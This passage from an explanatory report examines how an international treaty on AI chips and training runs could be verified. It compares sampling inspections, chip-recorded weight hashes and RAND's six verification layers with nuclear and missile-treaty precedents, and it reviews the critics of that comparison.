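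This comparison treats all items as equal, but examining a chip for physical tampering might take much longer than tipping a can or looking at a seal. Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. At that rate, 580,000 checks would require 580 inspectors, about twice the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

The third comparison is of the economic output lost to inspections. Nuclear energy sales make up about 0.4% of gross world product. If inspections stop an average nuclear facility for two days a year, they cost about 0.002% of gross world product. For AI, Baker supposes that AI chips produce all gross world product, that a violation requires 10,000 chips, and that each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Inspectors would then check about 0.023% of all chips each year, regardless of the total number, at a cost of about 0.006%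 of gross world product.

That is three times the nuclear figure, but it greatly exaggerates the loss by treating AI as the entire economy. Baker also assumes that inspectors could measure chip factories' output without halting production. If they couldn't, the estimate would be much too low. None of the three comparisons includes the cost of making chips with verification features or of the computing time those features use.

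### The estimate with current figures

The world has far fewer than 2.5 billion AI chips. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates for five large chip designers add up to about 21 million chips sold between 2022 and late 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* documentation, most of the ranges around individual estimates span a factor of about two, and the figures leave out smaller designers but include chips that owners have since retired.

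The total has certainly grown since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's AI computing capacity increased 2.6 times in a year. The number of chips has probably grown more slowly, because newer ones are more powerful. For example, shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of detection with one round a year, including a case where the total has doubled to 42 million chips.

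| Declared chips | 1,000 missing | 10,000 missing | 100,000 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2,300 | 230 | 22 |
| 21 million | 48,000 | 4,800 | 480 |
| 42 million | 97,000 | 9,700 | 970 |
| 2.5 billion | 5.8 million | 580,000 | 58,000 |

In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. About 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do that in a year at full theoretical speed. Real training would take more H100s because it is less efficient, though newer chips are faster, so fewer of them would be needed. Baker's range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips is therefore still reasonable for the largest runs, and inspectors could detect a violation involving that many chips with roughly 500 to 10,000 checks a year worldwide.

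Smaller training runs would take many more checks to catch. Shavit considered a run of about 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of the largest known run, in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. About 100 such chips could complete the run in a year, so catching it would take around 232,000 checks a year. Shavit estimated that this would require about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the IAEA has. The number of inspectors needed therefore depends heavily on how small a training run the treaty is meant to catch. If better algorithms allow developers to build dangerous models with less computing power, inspectors will have to look for smaller violations and check many more chips.

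The number of site visits still looks manageable. Epoch AI has counted 99 large AI data-centre sites, and the IAEA's 2,900 inspections a year would be enough to visit each of them 29 times. Much of the world's AI computing power is in an unknown number of other sites, but even a thousand sites could each be visited almost three times a year.

The United States would face more inspections than China. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. To have the same chance of catching the same violation in both countries, inspectors would have to check several times as many chips in the United States. The missile treaties gave each side the same quota of inspections, so American negotiators might find an unequal arrangement hard to defend at home.

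### From where a chip is to what it computes

An inspector who finds a chip in its declared place, with no sign of tampering, still does not know whether it has been used for a forbidden training run. Baker leaves this problem to Shavit, who proposes making the chips keep a record of what they compute.

Training a model adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the chips hold in memory. Under Shavit's proposal, a chip's built-in control software would pause the chip at random moments and copy its weights, so that the owner could not swap in false ones just beforehand. The owner would store the copy, while the chip or a trusted server would keep a hash, a short code that in practice only that exact copy could produce. For every training run, the owner would also keep a transcript with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.

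Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips or have them brought to a neutral site. For each chip, they would confirm the serial number, read the hashes and look for physical signs of tampering with the recording. They need the physical check because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its electronic protections, but most ways of doing so leave damage.

The owner would then have to provide a transcript of the training that accounts for each hash. The two sides would check together, without exposing the owner's data, that this training would have produced those weights. Shavit thinks it plausible that nobody could fake a matching transcript, because the weights depend so closely on the data and settings. Inspectors could tell from a genuine transcript whether the run had broken a rule, for instance by using too much computing power or training on code for cyberattacks.

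A check can succeed only if the chip has recorded something. Shavit suggests that chips record one copy every ten days on average, so a chip that trains for 30 days has about a 95% chance of having recorded at least one. Baker's sampling formula simplifies Shavit's by ignoring the roughly 5% chance that the chip has recorded none.

Shavit presents all this as an outline with unsolved problems. Repeating a whole training run to check its transcript would take as much computation as the original, and the result would not match exactly because the hardware introduces small variations. Inspectors also need a way to check the transcript without seeing the data, and they have to trust that the manufacturer has not built in a way for the chip's owner to switch off the recording.

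AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish that work from AI training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to run without the recording software, and inspectors could vouch only for the chips that the owner had agreed to let them monitor.

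## Objections to the nuclear comparison and later work on AI verification

Baker lists several differences between nuclear and AI verification in an appendix, including that nuclear inspectors never had to work out what a computer had been doing. Later critics have added more differences.

### Baker's own list

Nuclear and AI verification are alike mostly in the situation inspectors would face. Reactors and centrifuges have peaceful uses, and so do AI chips, so inspectors have to detect misuse, not just find the equipment. Even owners who comply have secrets in their equipment to protect. AI rules would have to cover companies as well as governments, as IAEA safeguards already do at privately owned nuclear plants. A state might gain a great deal by cheating, so verification has to work even when a government tries hard to hide a violation. Inspectors could also check inventories of chips,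 as they do with uranium.

Centrifuges leave distinctive particles behind when they make weapons-grade uranium, and such particles helped the IAEA expose undeclared work in Iran. Baker knows of nothing comparable for AI. If an owner moved the chips out before a challenge inspection, inspectors would find no residue from the training done there.

Governments agree less about the danger from AI than about the danger from nuclear weapons, so Baker expects them to accept only less burdensome checks, though this might change as the risks become more pressing. AI is easier to verify in one respect, because a few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced chips, whereas uranium sources and nuclear facilities are more spread out.

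Baker's list leaves out the copying of finished models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Sastry and colleagues' point that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Removing uranium from a plant creates a gap in the plant's accounts, but someone can copy a model's weights without moving any chips. Chip accounting can therefore help prevent forbidden training, but it cannot recover a model that already exists.

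### How other researchers have used the report

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many express doubt that rules on AI could be verified as well as nuclear ones were, because software is intangible, changes quickly and has many uses. Hatz presents Baker as a "counterpoint" because he argues that the problem might be manageable if inspectors focus on hardware and engineers prepare the methods early. Hatz also cites Baker as evidence that verifying AI is very hard. Both readings are fair, since Baker is optimistic only if those preparations are made.

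Little later work engages directly with Baker's argument. Hatz summarises it without testing whether the nuclear precedents support his conclusion, and critics writing in 2025 and 2026 mostly address the nuclear comparison in general.

The review also shows how Baker's question differs from those in related work. Hickey concludes from the INF Treaty that verification needs technical ways to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones. Ding studied American cooperation with other countries on nuclear safety and found that sharing the more complex technologies required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose that states agree to limit the spread of advanced AI and share its benefits, an arrangement that would need less invasive monitoring.

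Hatz mainly concludes that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, provides examples of approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This only partly defends Baker's argument, which requires some real similarity between the technologies. A difficulty that states overcame with missiles is reassuring only if the corresponding difficulty with chips is no worse.

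### Whether chips can stand in for uranium

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace disputes one such similarity in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Only a few materials can fuel a bomb, and the IAEA can use physics to estimate how much of each is enough for one. Nobody can make the same kind of estimate for computing power, because a model's danger also depends on its data, design and training methods. Private companies make and own most of the chips, whereas states have always controlled the material in weapons programmes.

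However, negotiators can choose a treaty limit that does not come from physics. The range limits in the INF Treaty were figures that negotiators agreed on and inspectors could check. Governments could likewise agree on a limit for computing power.

The harder problem is keeping such a limit useful as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Baker suggests updating the threshold so that it still covers high-risk development, which is one reason an AI treaty would need flexible legal powers. But each reduction in the threshold would make inspections more expensive.

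A broader objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. For this reason, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it conceptually flawed to base AI policy on the nuclear analogy. Baker's proposal is narrower than the policies that article criticises, since it covers only very large training runs in data centres. Still, chips in those data centres do much more lawful work than centrifuges do, so even under a narrow treaty, inspectors would encounter many activities it was not meant to restrict.

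Some critics have the Manhattan Project in mind rather than arms control. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. At a February 2026 roundtable, the Federation of American Scientists heard a related objection to using the Manhattan Project as a model for AI: private companies build most AI systems, so the American government cannot manage the risks through central secrecy or direct control. Private ownership affects who would have to accept inspections, but it does not show that inspections would fail.

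### Checks within a state and between states

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) criticise people who write about AI for switching between two kinds of nuclear verification without distinguishing them. One is the IAEA's work inside a state to check that its civilian nuclear programme is really civilian. The other is arms control verification, which tells the parties to an agreement whether the others are keeping to the limits they negotiated. Arms control verification has no standard form, and its methods range from intrusive inspections, such as those under the INF Treaty, to remote sensors that detect nuclear tests.

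Baker describes these systems separately but combines their methods in the chip scheme. The combination works technically, because a serial number is equally useful to inspectors from an international agency and from a rival government.

States' reasons for accepting nuclear inspections transfer less easily to AI. The American and Soviet governments each got to inspect the other. States without nuclear weapons accepted IAEA inspections as part of a wider bargain, which Panda describes in the Federation of American Scientists report. It gave them access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Panda thinks an equivalent bargain for AI would be hard to find. A chip treaty might need both arrangements, because the United States and China could offer each other inspections but would have to offer something else to other countries that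 make or host chips.

Panda and McKeon still consider verification one of the areas where nuclear experience is a useful guide to AI. They advise doing the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely, which is close to Baker's recommendation.

### Politics and technology

The two writers nevertheless expect politics to be the main obstacle for AI, as they believe it was for nuclear verification. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, takes nearly the opposite view, attributing nuclear non-proliferation largely to technology because rivals could not trust each other's promises until they had tools to check them.

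Nuclear history partly supports each side. Satellites allowed the superpowers to agree on limits in 1972 without admitting inspectors. But inspectors under the later missile treaties sometimes needed only a tape measure, so a lack of equipment cannot explain why those inspections took so long to begin.

The test ban talks of 1963 show both obstacles. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Better instruments would have reduced that doubt, but each government had to decide how much doubt it would accept.

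More recently, politics has been the larger problem. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) cites the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up as key reasons New START ended without a successor. Better inspection equipment would not have ended the war or removed those worries. Perry World House doubts that the old treaty-based approach can work with three major nuclear powers, but thinks concern about AI has created new momentum for cooperation.

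In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode that followed their *Foreign Affairs* essay, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. But the two tasks overlap. The IAEA starts from records that plant operators keep and governments pass on. A country that required its own data centres to keep reliable records of their chips and training runs would already have much of what an international inspector would ask for.

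### What inspections reveal, and how soon

Daley examines a possible agreement between the United States and China in which each would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. The two countries could keep developing AI, but each would have less reason to fear a surprise.

Daley worries mainly that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Restricting inspectors' access to protect secrets leaves more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the treaty can cite that doubt to demand further checks. AI sharpens this conflict because better analysis tools help inspectors both find violations and infer things they were never meant to learn.

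Cryptography offers a partial answer. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result is correct without revealing the data. A developer might use them to show that a training run stayed within a limit. The inspecting country would learn little else from that check, but it would still need some assurance that the developer had not left out other runs.

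Daley also asks whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. Most estimates for chip inspections assume one round a year, but a developer could finish a forbidden training run in a few months and copy the model elsewhere.

Inspectors could come more often, which would be expensive but not absurd. Each round would need 4,800 checks for a 90% chance of noticing 10,000 missing chips among 21 million. Weekly rounds would add up to about 250,000 checks a year, which would take 250 inspectors at Shavit's assumed rate. Visiting all 99 large data-centre sites in Epoch AI's count every week would take more than 5,000 visits a year, compared with the IAEA's 2,900 inspections.

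The chips' own records are a tighter constraint. If a chip saves a copy of its weights every ten days on average, as Shavit suggests, the chance that it saves one during a week of forbidden training is only about 50%. To get results within a week, inspectors would have to check about twice as many chips or make the chips save copies more often.

None of these measures would help if the leading country did not want an agreement. Daley notes that some nuclear treaties rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability. In AI, a large enough lead might bring a lasting advantage, and a country that expected to gain that advantage would have little reason to warn its rival. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue similarly that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. This seriously limits Baker's comparison, because the nuclear precedents show what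 rivals accepted when each expected to remain vulnerable to the other's weapons.

### From one method to six

In 2025, Baker, Kulp and three colleagues published *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that draws on existing studies and 18 expert interviews. The 2023 report relied on mechanisms built into chips and covered only AI development. The 2025 paper also covers mass deployment (the large-scale use of finished models) and describes several ways to check chips that lack such mechanisms. It applies to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

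A treaty that also covered deployment could include different kinds of rules. For example, states might agree to test whether a new model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to release it widely only after dealing with any unacceptable risks. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the model running in a data centre was the one that had passed the tests.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals:

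- confirming that models and their outputs were produced in the way the developer declared;
- confirming that the declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as acceptable test results;
- accounting for all the computing done in known data centres;
- establishing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips that could be used for violations.

The first two concern what a state has declared, and the last two what it may have left out. The third has no close equivalent in Baker's chip accounting, which tracks chips rather than the computations they run.

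The paper proposes six "layers" of verification. Each would meet all four subgoals by its own means, so a complete layer could in principle verify compliance alone.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
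| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much computing took place | Analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

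The two external devices address a weakness in the 2023 approach because some versions could be attached to chips already sold without suitable built-in mechanisms. Chips working together on a large model constantly exchange data, which a network tap could capture. A trusted computer could then check whether that traffic matches the work the owner declared.

Sensors would support bookkeeping closer to the IAEA's. If power readings suggested that a data centre did 100 units of computing in a month, but the declared jobs accounted for 90, the owner would have to explain the other 10. Trusted computers would also repeat parts of the declared jobs to confirm that the jobs were genuine.

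This method depends on accurate measurements. If the estimate of total computing could be off by 5%, the owner of 100,000 chips might divert the work of 5,000 unnoticed. Two sites of that size would provide the equivalent of 10,000 chips, the lower end of Baker's range for a serious violation. An owner might also claim that a declared job ran slowly and use the spare capacity for something else. Researchers therefore need to predict how efficiently each job should run and how much power it should draw.

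Hidden data centres remain a problem because inspectors cannot install taps or power meters in buildings they do not know about. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies could help find them, but the paper describes the effectiveness of all three as unclear. It treats satellite images and public information as useful supplements rather than as a separate layer.

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", but some could fail together, as in Baker's earlier chip scheme. Whistleblowing and interviews are both weak against a small, loyal group of staff. Network taps and sensors both depend on trusted computers for analysis, so if those computers share a design, a flaw in it could undermine both.

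The methods that depend on people need relatively little preparation and could provide some assurance early. The other three could probably be evaded until researchers made substantial progress. The remaining work includes comparing scanned chips with their published designs to find hidden features, detecting code written to fool a partial rerun, and building tamper-proof enclosures for servers. The paper recommends funding, pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat the methods.

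It also warns that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. For example, if a built-in chip feature could enforce rules as well as check them, several parties should have to approve its use.

Even perfect verification would not guarantee a good treaty, because inspectors might prove that a training run stayed below a badly chosen limit. Baker and colleagues leave the choice of effective rules to separate research, so Panda's objection about computing power still applies.

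### The state of the work in 2026

When the RAND paper appeared in 2025, many of the technologies it described had not been built or seriously tested. The Federation of American Scientists reported in February 2026 that experts at its roundtable doubted governments could create a complete AI counterpart to the nuclear non-proliferation system. Several preferred to start with small agreements, voluntary commitments and regular meetings between experts. Their preference fits Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system, although voluntary commitments would not give inspectors the legal powers that Baker considers important.

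On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed the request, an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodo argues that verification technology could let the United States and China slow down together without relying on trust.

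The letter is encouraging because people inside the industry were asking for the tools, whereas governments negotiating IAEA nuclear safeguards often resisted intrusive checks to protect their industries. But employees do not decide which inspections their companies or governments will accept.
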